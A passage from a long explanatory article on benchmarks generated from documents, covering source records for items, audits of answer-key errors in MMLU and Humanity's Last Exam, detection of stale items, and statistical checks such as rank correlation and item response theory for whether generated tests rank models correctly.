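Wang and colleagues argue that because TestAgent's retrieved knowledge is traceable, "the generated questions and criteria remain verifiable". The method could support this if a builder saved the passages retrieved for each question and its criteria, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. Wang and colleagues prompt the generator model to list only the questions or only the criteria, and the conversation history stores questions, answers and scores.

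The published criteria for allergic shock include a cure rate of 80% and an incidence of 0.001%, without a passage, source or date for either. A doctor who doubts these figures has no reference to look up. A link to the disease record would let the doctor confirm that the figures appear there, but not that they are correct.

### Six claims about one item

Anyone who relies on a benchmark item accepts several claims about it, and a source link helps with some much more than others.

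| Claim | What a source link contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The passage exists | Settles the claim, if the builder keeps a copy | Nothing |
| The passage supports the key | Makes the claim checkable | Somebody to read the passage |
| The passage is correct and current | Gives an auditor a place to start | Later versions, other sources, an expert |
| No other answer is right | Very little | Experts, answers from people or models |
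| The question matters for the intended use | Nothing | Practitioners, authentic questions |
| The score reflects the ability named | Nothing | Experiments with the whole benchmark |

Software can help check whether sources support a statement, but it can miss omissions. In *Auto-Benchmark Card*, Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) have a model write descriptions of benchmarks and then score each statement from 0 (the sources contradict it) to 1 (the sources support it). In their example of an omission, a source names English and Spanish as a benchmark's main languages and adds that some questions address Portuguese. A description that lists only Portuguese would pass. An answer key can mislead in the same way, so a checker also needs the text around the quoted words.

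Checking whether the source is correct is a separate task that audits often omit. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests how models handle misleading context. Six annotators from the research group that built it reviewed 150 of its 959 main items and passed 149. They assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended construction, so the result is good evidence of careful construction but not of factual accuracy. To check the 80% figure in the TestAgent example, an auditor would have to find the study behind it rather than rely on the disease record, which also recommends eggs to allergy patients.

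Even a correct passage can't rule out other answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reviews questions from MMLU, the widely used test of general knowledge, including one about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013. The website Our World in Data seems to confirm the stored answer, but a survey by Transparency International conflicts with it. The question would have looked sound to a reader who had only a link to the website.

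Reviewers can't tell from a source link whether a question is worth asking. The trivial wind-farm question about a GIS technician, for example, links to the correct table. Even a benchmark made entirely of sound, relevant questions may measure careful reading instead of professional judgment.

### A filled-in source record

A web address is a poor source record because the page behind it can change or disappear. The table shows a fuller record for one item. The rules, the item and all the details are invented.

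| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | VS-0412, version 2 |
| Question | How soon must a clinic report a vaccine storage failure? |
| Key | Within 24 hours of discovering it |
| Document version | *Vaccine Storage Rules*, 3rd edition, in force since 1 March 2026; replaces the 2nd edition |
| Stored copy | PDF downloaded on 4 April 2026, with its digital fingerprint |
| Location | Section 4.2, first paragraph, page 17 |
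| Quoted span | "Clinics must report a storage failure within 24 hours of discovering it." |
| Other passages needed | Section 1.3, which defines "storage failure" |
| Retrieval query | "reporting a vaccine storage failure" |
| Passages returned | Sections 4.2, 4.3 and 6.1, in that order |
| Generation | Name and version of the generator model, full prompt, date |
| Reviewer | A pharmacist, 12 May 2026. Changed "provider" to "clinic" because section 4.3 gives pharmacies three days |

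The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file. If anybody changes the file, the code no longer matches. The quoted span lets software check the wording, subject to the limits of fuzzy matching, and the location lets a person read the surrounding text. The reviewer's note explains why the question is worded as it is, so nobody later changes "clinic" back to "provider".

Existing benchmarks keep parts of such a record. Each item in ChronoPlay (He et al.) includes the question, the answer, the reference passages, the topic, a date, and the names of things in the game. These fields are enough to check an answer against its source, but they don't identify the prompt, the generator model or any reviewer.

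The builder should save the record of an item's sources while writing the item, because a model may not be able to reconstruct it later. *DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models cite the evidence for their answers, using 1,000 tasks on conversations and documents that change over time. Across eleven set-ups with GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, 79–92% of the responses with correct content left some of the necessary evidence uncited. In one task, the model correctly concluded that a reported total of 365 deaths exceeded a user's threshold of 350, but it cited an earlier chatbot reply as the source for the total instead of the news report.

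Some of these omissions come from retrieval failures, since a model can't cite a passage it never received. But even when the researchers supplied all the evidence they had annotated, the citations scored an F1 of only 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Disputes, faulty batches and coverage

Suppose a developer complains that its model was marked wrong for answering "three days" to the question about clinics. Anyone with the record can read sections 4.2 and 4.3 and see that the answer key is right. The complaint would have been fair if the question had still said "provider", because the answer would have depended on the kind of provider.

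The record would also help the builder find similar mistakes. The retriever returned section 4.3, so the generator model had the pharmacies' exception but failed to account for it. The builder should then check other items from the same model and prompt. If the retriever had missed section 4.3, the builder would need to recheck items from the same query instead.

Some of MMLU's chemistry answer keys differ from the answers in the original source. Gema and colleagues could not determine why, because the benchmark's makers documented little of how they prepared the questions.

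Correcting an answer key also changes past scores. A version number on each item lets readers see which key a published score used and recalculate the score. *MisleadQA* instead left the one item that failed its audit in the released set, along with the recorded responses. This keeps old and new scores comparable and is reasonable if the builder publishes a list of known faults.

The location fields also make coverage reports easy to produce and check. Anyone can count the items from each document or section and see which sections have none. Records of rejected items also help readers judge coverage. If reviewers threw out most questions on tables, for example, readers should know that the benchmark hardly tests tables.

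### Finding stale items

ChronoPlay uses its records to decide which questions to replace when a game changes. When the game's developer publishes an announcement, a language model lists the entities in it, such as weapons, characters and places. Software then marks as stale every item that shares at least one entity with the announcement:

$$D_{\text{stale}} = \{\, d \in D : \sigma(d) \cap \sigma_{\text{new}} \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

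Here $D$ is the current set of items, $\sigma(d)$ is the set of entities in item $d$, and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the set of entities in the announcement. ChronoPlay removes the stale items and generates new ones on the same topics. In one update for *PUBG Mobile*, 34.4% of the questions were new because the game's facts had changed.

The rule can delete good items and keep bad ones. Suppose a notice shortens the pharmacies' deadline for reporting a storage failure. Because the notice mentions storage failures, the rule would delete the item about clinics, although its answer is still right. Suppose another notice says that all deadlines count working days only. Because that notice mentions neither clinics nor storage failures, the rule would keep the item, although its answer may now be wrong.

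Needless deletions waste little work when a model writes and checks the replacements, as in ChronoPlay. But if a pharmacist has reviewed every item, each needless deletion discards some of that work, so the builder should use the rule to choose items for review instead of deleting them.

ChronoPlay also adds each announcement to its collection without removing the passages that the announcement makes obsolete. A replacement question can therefore draw on an outdated passage. The item's date may not show this, because ChronoPlay gives each item the date of its newest passage, even when its other passages are older.

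DuSE-Bench follows changes more closely by linking each document to its direct predecessor. Cheng and colleagues break documents into separate factual statements, each tied to the passage it came from. They then compare the same property of the same thing in the two versions and record a change only when both versions provide evidence for it. They don't count a fact that appears in only one version as an addition or a withdrawal.

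With links from each question to its source, a builder can keep a question when a new edition leaves the relevant facts unchanged. The builder can also keep questions about earlier versions, which a user may need. For example, a court deciding a case from 2024 may need the rule that applied then.

For the item about clinics, software could compare section 4.2 in the third and fourth editions and send the item to a reviewer if the quoted sentence had changed. It should do the same for section 1.3, since a new definition of "storage failure" could change the answer even if the quoted sentence stayed the same. DuSE-Bench stores every passage or conversation turn needed to answer each task, so software could make a similar comparison there.

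The tasks still needed human review despite this linking. In their final review, Cheng and colleagues revised the request or reference response in 262 of the 1,000 tasks. The paper does not sort these revisions by type, so some may have been small.

### What audits of established benchmarks found

MMLU, which is older than most document-based benchmarks, contains questions that students helped collect from free online sources. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 questions in each of its 57 subjects, looking up the original source wherever they could find it. More than 9% of the sampled questions had errors. Accounting for differences in subject size, the researchers estimate an error rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions, including a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent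 Ebola outbreaks.

Many of the errors seem to come from copying. Some chemistry questions spanned several lines in the source, and the software took part of the question as option A and dropped option D. Wrong keys on easy virology questions also point to faulty extraction, mostly from the textbook *Human Virology*. In early versions of *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese financial certification exams, reviewers also found questions that included the words "continued on the next page" and lists of conditions that software had mistaken for answer options. Anyone who compares such an item with the original page will see the problem at once.

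In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how nearly 1,000 experts wrote difficult questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors had to give a detailed explanation of each answer, along with their name and institution. They did not have to supply a source document, and they could use unpublished research. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed to answer, which favours questions with wrong answer keys.

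FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for literature research, compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published work. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. Scale AI later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%, so the figure depends partly on what counts as an error.

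If citations had been required, reviewers would probably have caught some of these errors, because they can compare an answer with a named paper in a few minutes. That check would not have caught an answer that one paper supports and others contradict.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 public questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up about three-quarters of the exam, but they are not all necessarily wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, and many uncertain items may be fine.

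The change in scores better indicates how many items had serious faults. After the revisions, the score of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions. On the subset of these with a revised question or answer key, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text-only questions must have had such a revision (9.95 divided by 38.04). The gain may be somewhat inflated because the researchers used models' answers as evidence when finding and repairing errors. Experts made the final decisions, but the models' answers may have influenced some of them.

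Two of the repaired items show when a source link helps and when it might not. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so no solution could fit the numbers. A link to a table of masses would have exposed the mistake. A computing question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If both are the same model, the acceptance rate is exactly 1 in theory. The contributor had put it below 1, reasoning that chips introduce small numerical differences. This mistake was in the reasoning, so a link to a correct description of the method would not necessarily have revealed it.

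| Fault | Where auditors found it | Would a source link expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key differs from the source's own answer | MMLU, college chemistry | Yes |
| Software garbled the question or options | MMLU, *JFinBench* | Yes, with the original page |
| Wrong figures in the question | Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry | Yes, if the record covers the question as well as the key |
| Question assumes US law without naming the country | MMLU, professional law | Often, because the source shows the country |
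| Reliable sources disagree | MMLU, global facts | No |
| Author reasoned wrongly | Humanity's Last Exam, computing | Rarely |

In some benchmarks, better source links won't remove most of the errors. PubHealthBench has a link for every question, yet its estimated error rate of 5.5% is close to MMLU's. The comparison is loose because the two tests cover different subjects, but most of the known faults in PubHealthBench are questions with a second correct option, which a reader can't detect by following the source link.

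### Public records and private ones

Publishing complete records makes a benchmark easier to check, but also easier for models to memorise. Each record contains a question, its answer and the supporting sentence, so it is well suited to training. It also includes the prompt, which a developer could use to generate thousands of similar questions and train a model on them.

Models may also memorise a benchmark's errors. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models scored at least as high on MMLU's faulty questions as on its sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should usually lose marks when the answer key is wrong, so the researchers suggest that the models may have seen these questions and keys in training.

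If the items, the source corpus or both are private, outsiders have to trust the builder's own checks. The builder may have to keep some sources private, such as hospital records and internal company documents.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have memorised some of the public ones. This comparison requires the two sets to be equally sound. The public questions went through a period of public comment, and outsiders have since repaired many of them. The repairs by Zhai and colleagues raised GPT-5.2's score by almost ten points. Repairing only the public set could therefore produce a gap of that size without any memorisation.

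A builder can also publish the full records of a small random sample and keep the rest private. If outside experts find faults in 10 of 200 published items, the error rate for the whole benchmark is about 5%, with a margin of about three percentage points. The sample has to be random because otherwise the builder could publish only the best items. *MisleadQA* fixed its audit sample before the annotators started, using a published number and a standard formula to select items within each category, so anyone with the full list can repeat the selection.

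When even a sample is too sensitive to publish, outside reviewers can inspect the private records under a confidentiality agreement. They should choose which items to read, see the source documents, and be free to publish the errors they find, including how many answer keys the documents didn't support and how many questions had a second correct answer. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, but that is easier than trusting the builder's check of its own questions.

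A builder can also publish old questions with their sources once nobody uses them for scoring, for example every six months if the test gets new questions that often. Errors would be found too late to correct the original rankings while they were in use, but the builder could recalculate the scores and fix the prompts before writing more questions. Patient records would need a different arrangement because they remain confidential after the test ends.

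## Testing whether the benchmark ranks models correctly

Most people who build a benchmark want to know which of several systems to use, so scores that are too high or too low for every system do little harm if the ranking is correct. The usual check is to test the same systems on generated questions and on human-written questions from the same field, then compare the two rankings.

### Rank correlation with four systems

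Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, counts pairs of systems:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Four systems form six pairs. If one pair is reversed, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Two reversed pairs give 0.33, three give 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

The other common measure, Spearman's rho, uses the distance $d_i$ between a system's positions in the two rankings of $n$ systems:

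$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking of four gives a Spearman's rho of 0.80 but a Kendall's tau of 0.67, so values of the two coefficients aren't directly comparable.

Comparisons of four systems are fragile because reversing one close pair changes tau by 0.33. A ranking can also score well by luck. Of the 24 possible orders, nine get at most two pairs wrong, so a random ranking reaches a tau of 0.33 or better 37.5% of the time and 0.67 or better one time in six.

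The choice of systems also affects tau. If one of the four is so weak that any test would rank it last, three of the six pairs are bound to agree. Tau would then average 0.5 even if the test ordered the other three at random.

Larger groups of models can still give misleading results when the models are too similar. Bommarito (2026) compared how two tasks in *SHELF*, a library cataloguing benchmark, ranked the same models. The rank correlation was 0.450 for the first nine models to finish, all of them small, and 0.815 for all 24.

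### YourBench's copy of seven MMLU subjects

Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to imitate seven MMLU subjects. They generated multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style from a few Wikipedia pages on each subject, then tested the same models on the original and generated questions. Both sets ranked the models identically by average score across the seven subjects, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The correlation was only 0.30 across the 56 individual combinations of model and subject.

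The paper mentions eight models in one place and seven data points behind the averages in another. Eight is correct, and seven is the number of subjects. The results table lists eight models, all from 2023 or 2024, and averaging their subject scores reproduces the identical ranking and the linear correlation of 0.96 that the paper reports. Several averages printed in the table don't match its subject scores, and using the printed averages would give a rank correlation of 0.93.

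The gap between 1.00 and 0.30 arises because YourBench changed the difficulty of some subjects much more than others. The last column below gives the rank correlation within each subject, calculated from the published scores.

| Subject | Average on MMLU | Average on generated questions | Rank correlation of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83% | 48% | 0.88 |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | 0.93 |
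| International law | 79% | 77% | 0.98 |
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Nutrition | 75% | 78% | 0.93 |
| Anatomy | 66% | 73% | 0.93 |
| Virology | 51% | 58% | 0.92 |

On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B, the best of the models, scored 91% in social science, and Qwen1 7B, one of the weakest, scored 44% in virology. On the generated questions in those subjects, they scored 52% and 55%, respectively. The analysis of 56 points counts this as a reversal, although Qwen2.5 72B did better than Qwen1 7B in both subjects on both tests. Averaging each model's scores over the subjects removes these shifts in subject difficulty because every model takes the same seven tests.

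For someone testing a single field, the relevant evidence is the correlations within subjects, which are good, at 0.81 to 0.98. They don't need the 0.30, which includes comparisons between fields, or the 1.00, which depends on averaging over seven fields.

They also make the agreement look somewhat better than it is. The same two models came last and second to last in every subject on both tests, which alone accounts for agreement on 13 of the 28 model pairs. Rankings of more closely matched models were less reliable. In social science, nutrition and anatomy, Qwen2.5 7B beat Llama 3 70B, a model about ten times its size, on the generated questions but scored 4 to 8 points lower on MMLU.

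Some of the disagreement is noise, because the generated astronomy test had only 71 questions and five of the eight models answered between 47 and 51 of them correctly. Luck also contributed to the perfect ranking of averages, since the models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.6 points of each other on the generated questions.

MMLU is also an imperfect standard. More than half of the virology questions sampled from it contain errors, so a better virology test should produce some different results.

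### When the answering model changes

van Elburg and colleagues ran a test closer to the work of a company choosing a document assistant. Of their four datasets, SQuAD has short factual questions and ASQA has deliberately ambiguous ones, while Launchpad and Sales are the two sets from Pega's internal assistants. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and answers from a simple prompt, without any later filtering.

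The first experiment varied the retrieval settings and kept the answering model fixed. The standard system retrieved up to five passages that were similar enough to the question. One variant retrieved a single passage, another retrieved up to ten, and a third always retrieved ten, however poor the match. The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The Sales comparison included only four models because Pega had withdrawn the Llama model.

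The researchers ranked the systems by eight measures, including overlap with the reference answer's wording, similarity in meaning, a judge model's ratings, and how often a system declined to answer. The table shows Kendall's tau between the human and generated rankings, averaged over the eight measures.

| Dataset | Retrieval settings varied | Answering model varied |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.44 | 0.29 |
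| ASQA | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Launchpad | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Sales | 0.56 | −0.33 |

Agreement with the human ranking was fair when retrieval varied, with slightly more than one pair in six reversed on average, but the generated questions were close to useless for ranking when the answering model varied. On Sales, all three measures of shared wording gave −1.00, a complete reversal of the human ranking. Because the three measure much the same thing, this is closer to one bad result than three.

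van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is a mismatch between the tasks. Generated questions tend to be simpler and more specific than real ones, which leaves less room for different good answers. That should affect a comparison of answering models more than one of retrieval settings, because different models write in different styles while a single model's answers all look alike. The second explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers, so the generated test may favour GPT-4o's own style.

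The results fit the first explanation better. Two of the measures, faithfulness to the retrieved passages and relevance to the question, don't use the reference answer, yet they still ranked the models inconsistently, so the style of the reference answers can't be the whole cause. GPT-4o's influence on the questions might still play a part.

A third possibility is that about 100 human questions per dataset are too few to rank similar models. Suppose two models differ on 20 of 100 right-or-wrong questions, and one model gets 12 of those right while the other gets 8. The gap is 4 points with a standard error of about 4.5, so another 100 questions from the same people could easily reverse it. Ranking the models separately on two halves of the human questions would have shown how much agreement to expect from any test, but the paper doesn't do this. It also has no significance tests, though these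 would mean little with only four or five systems.

The retrieval experiment was probably also the easier of the two. Systems that retrieved more passages scored higher on most measures with both kinds of question, so a test could rank the systems well mainly by detecting that one passage is worse than ten. The result is therefore weak evidence that generated questions can be used to choose between two good retrievers.

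### More favourable results with 13 models

Majurski and Matuszek compared generated and human questions on 12 existing datasets, using 100 passages from each. A model first rewrote the human questions to make sense without their passages, and added wrong options where a question had none. Thirteen models of very different sizes then answered both sets. With questions from a mixture of five generator models, the Spearman correlation between model scores on the two sets was 0.91 for multiple choice.

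For open-ended questions, the same mixture reached only 0.61. This part of the study most resembles van Elburg and colleagues' second experiment. The two results are easier to reconcile than they appear from the headline figures, because both studies found weaker agreement when models wrote free answers and a judge or a similarity measure scored them.

The correlation depended heavily on which model generated the questions. For multiple choice, it ranged from 0.25 with Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest generator, to 0.92 with Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini, though a capable model, put so much detail into its questions that every model tested scored close to 100%, and the correlation fell to 0.75. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that long questions activate the relevant knowledge in the target model, which makes the answer easier to find.

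Llama-4-Maverick had also rewritten the human questions, which might have made the two sets more alike, but rewriting them with either of two other models changed the results very little. A larger problem is that the researchers needed human questions to identify the best generator, and someone building a benchmark in a field without an existing test has none to compare with. The best generator for multiple-choice questions was also not the best for open-ended ones, where Gemma 3 27B reached 0.85.

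A second comparison is closer to how people build tests of knowledge. The researchers generated questions from open textbooks in six subjects to stand in for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.83, even though the textbooks had no direct connection with MMLU-Pro's questions.

They also generated tests from two recent research papers, and these ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. This is weaker evidence, because two generated tests can rank models similarly while sharing the same faults.

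### Tests that are easier but rank alike

Bommarito set out to check Majurski and Matuszek's claim on other material. Unlike the other benchmarks here, SHELF uses models to write its documents instead of its questions. It contains 62,899 texts, each written to a specified subject and style, and the main task is to assign each text to one of 21 Library of Congress subject classes. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models on this task, then again on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and on real catalogue records.

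| Comparison | Spearman | 95% interval | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61–0.98 | 0.761 |
| SHELF and catalogue records | 0.765 | 0.43–0.96 | 0.645 |
| Gutenberg and catalogue records | 0.958 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.841 |

The last row gives the reference point that van Elburg and colleagues lacked, which is the agreement between two human-written collections. That agreement was 0.958, so ranking models with the generated texts was probably somewhat less accurate, although the intervals overlap. The intervals are wide even with 24 models, so a comparison of four can establish little.

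Bommarito set the criterion for success before running three more kinds of task, such as retrieving texts on a given subject. The correlation had to reach 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero. All the comparisons passed, with or without the three weakest models, though the lowest correlation without them was 0.655.

The scores themselves did not carry over from SHELF to Gutenberg. A simple classifier trained and tested on SHELF scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the same kind of classifier trained and tested on Gutenberg scored 0.51. The SHELF-trained classifier scored 0.32 on Gutenberg. SHELF is easier partly because its texts contain the name of their own subject about three times as often as the Gutenberg passages do. When Bommarito deleted such words, scores fell by about 3.4 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

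Gill, Ravichander and Marasović found a similar pattern with questions in *What has been lost with synthetic evaluation?* (2025). According to Bommarito's summary, they had models write new versions of two reading tests. The new versions were valid under the original annotator guidelines but easier for models than the human-written originals. A builder who checks only whether each item is valid would miss the drop in difficulty.

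An easier test can still rank systems correctly, as SHELF did, until scores approach the maximum. If three systems would score 70%, 80% and 90% on human-written questions and 97%, 98% and 99% on generated ones, the order is right but the gaps have shrunk from ten points to one, which is two questions on a 200-question test.

### When one model writes and takes the test

In TestAgent's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 marked its own answers to questions it had written. If it strongly favoured those answers, it should have come first. Wang and colleagues report these scores out of 100 for the top four models in each domain:

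| Place | Medicine | Law | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, 67.54 | GPT-4o, 70.99 | GPT-4o, 57.84 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-72B, 66.95 | Qwen2.5-72B, 70.34 | Qwen2.5-72B, 57.38 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3, 65.67 | DeepSeek-V3, 68.28 | DeepSeek-V3, 52.73 |
| 4 | Ministral-8B, 64.70 | Qwen2.5-7B, 64.96 | Llama-3.1-70B, 49.10 |

This rules out a bias large enough to lift DeepSeek-V3 above GPT-4o, but not a smaller one. In medicine, a one-point bonus would have been enough to keep DeepSeek-V3 ahead of the much smaller Ministral-8B. A bias could also help other models whose answers resemble DeepSeek-V3's, and the table wouldn't show it.

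GPT-4o also had a conflict of interest, because it rated every model's professionalism and stability, including its own. It rated itself joint first for professionalism in all three domains, but in law it rated DeepSeek-V3 as more stable than itself. These ratings do not affect GPT-4o's lead in the table, where DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring.

Measuring the bias requires at least two generators, each tested on both sets of questions. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on questions that A wrote and trails by 2 points on questions that B wrote (the figures are invented). If $\delta$ is A's true lead and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the bonuses that each model gets on its own questions, then

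$$\delta + b_A = 6, \qquad \delta - b_B = -2.$$

Subtracting gives $b_A + b_B = 8$. If the two bonuses are equal, each is 4 points and A's true lead is 2. Questions from these two models alone can't show whether the bonuses are equal, but adding questions from a third model or from people could.

The model that scores the answers should also be separate from the one that wrote the questions. Otherwise, when that model is itself tested, its preference for its own answers can't be distinguished from its advantage on its own questions. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they don't need a model to score them.

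### Separating training questions from test questions

The same circularity arises when builders generate questions for both training and testing. For *Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)*, Doan, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated about 6,500 questions from defence documents, each with the passages that support its answer. The questions ask a system to find, explain, summarise, generate or provide something. Training Llama-3.1-8B on DoRA's questions raised the model's success rate by up to 26% and cut its rate of unsupported statements by 47%.

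A gain like that is hard to interpret if one model wrote both the training and the test questions, because the trained model may have learned patterns specific to the question-writing model, such as its usual phrasing or answer length. The revised version of the paper, *A Benchmark Construction and Evaluation Framework for Specialist Domains* (2026), calls this problem "same-pipeline circularity" and addresses it by using Claude Sonnet to write the training questions and GPT-4o to write the test questions, from separate sets of documents.

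Using different models to generate the training and test questions makes it less likely that the trained model is rewarded for copying one model's style, and using different documents stops it from memorising answers. But both sets use the same five question types, so the trained model has seen thousands of questions in the test's format, while the general-purpose models have not. The two generator models may also share habits. The trained model's lead may therefore shrink on questions from defence staff, and a few dozen human-written questions would test this directly.

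Doan and colleagues also report that the general-purpose models scored about the same as one another. Either those models are equally good at answering questions about defence documents, or the test can't detect the differences between them.

### Finding questions that separate systems

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam boards have used for decades, can help decide between those possibilities. In *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024) applied it to multiple-choice questions that a model had generated from four collections: Amazon's troubleshooting guides, research paper abstracts, StackExchange questions, and company filings.

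The theory gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each question three properties. The probability of a correct answer to question $i$ is

$$p_i(\theta) = g_i + \frac{1 - g_i}{1 + e^{-d_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The guessing factor $g_i$ is the chance that a very weak system picks the right option, which should be about 0.25 with four plausible options. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability level at which a system's chance of answering correctly is halfway between $g_i$ and 1. The discrimination $d_i$ determines how sharply that chance rises around that level.

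The table applies the formula to a weak system with ability −1 and a strong one with ability 1. The four questions are invented, and each has a guessing factor of 0.25.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weak system correct | Strong system correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 | 2 | 34% | 91% |
| Vague | 0 | 0.3 | 57% | 68% |
| Too easy | −3 | 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Too hard | 3 | 2 | 25% | 26% |

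Only the first question separates the two systems well. The last two might separate much weaker or much stronger systems, so low discrimination and unsuitable difficulty are different faults. Negative discrimination would mean strong systems do worse than weak ones on a question, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key.

Guinet and colleagues didn't know the systems' abilities or the questions' properties in advance, so they estimated both from the test results. They recorded which systems answered each question correctly, then used software to search for the values that made these results most probable. The systems included 45 combinations of five retrievers, three models and three prompts, which contained zero, one or two worked examples.

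To decide how much a question reveals about systems at a given ability, they calculated its information. Let $s_i$ be how far such a system has got from pure guessing (0) towards certainty (1), so that $p_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)s_i$. The information is then

$$I_i = d_i^2\,s_i^2\,\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

A question's information grows with the square of its discrimination. For a system of ability 0, the useful question provides 0.6 units and the vague one 0.0135, so replacing one useful question would take about 44 vague ones.

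The researchers then repeatedly removed questions with low discrimination and re-estimated all the values, aiming to distinguish better among the strongest systems. The exams on troubleshooting guides and research abstracts instead became more informative mainly about systems of low to medium ability. For the company filings, the exam's informativeness changed mostly at high ability, but it did not improve steadily from round to round.

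A useful addition was to split a system's ability into parts for its model, its retriever and its prompt:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{retriever}} + \theta_{\text{prompt}}$$

On the company filings, replacing a poor embedding retriever with a combined keyword and embedding search raised ability by 1.61, while replacing Mistral-7B with Llama 2 70B raised it by 0.66. Both models date from 2023, so the comparison may differ for current ones. Separating the retriever's contribution from the model's also assumes that a better retriever helps every model equally, which is doubtful because a model that already knows the answer gains little from a passage containing it.

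Using item response theory to remove uninformative questions can make a generated test worse. A question has high discrimination if the systems that get it right also do well on the other questions. Suppose 90 questions ask for details of a document's wording and ten require professional judgment, and the systems that are good at one kind are not good at the other. The procedure will delete the ten because their discrimination is low, and the remaining test will be more consistent but will no longer measure professional judgment.

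The values also depend on which systems answered the questions. In the study, the values for each question's three properties came from only a few dozen answers, and the systems that gave those answers shared models and retrievers. A question that separated Mistral-7B from Llama 2 70B may be far too easy to separate two models of late 2026. A builder can check for this by choosing questions based on one group of systems and testing whether those questions also separate a second group that includes newer models.

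Deleting a question because every system gets it right makes sense only for ranking. A hospital would still want to know that every candidate system recommends adrenaline for allergic shock, and that the one it chooses still does after an update. The builder can leave such questions out of the ranking and report them as a separate list that every system has to pass.
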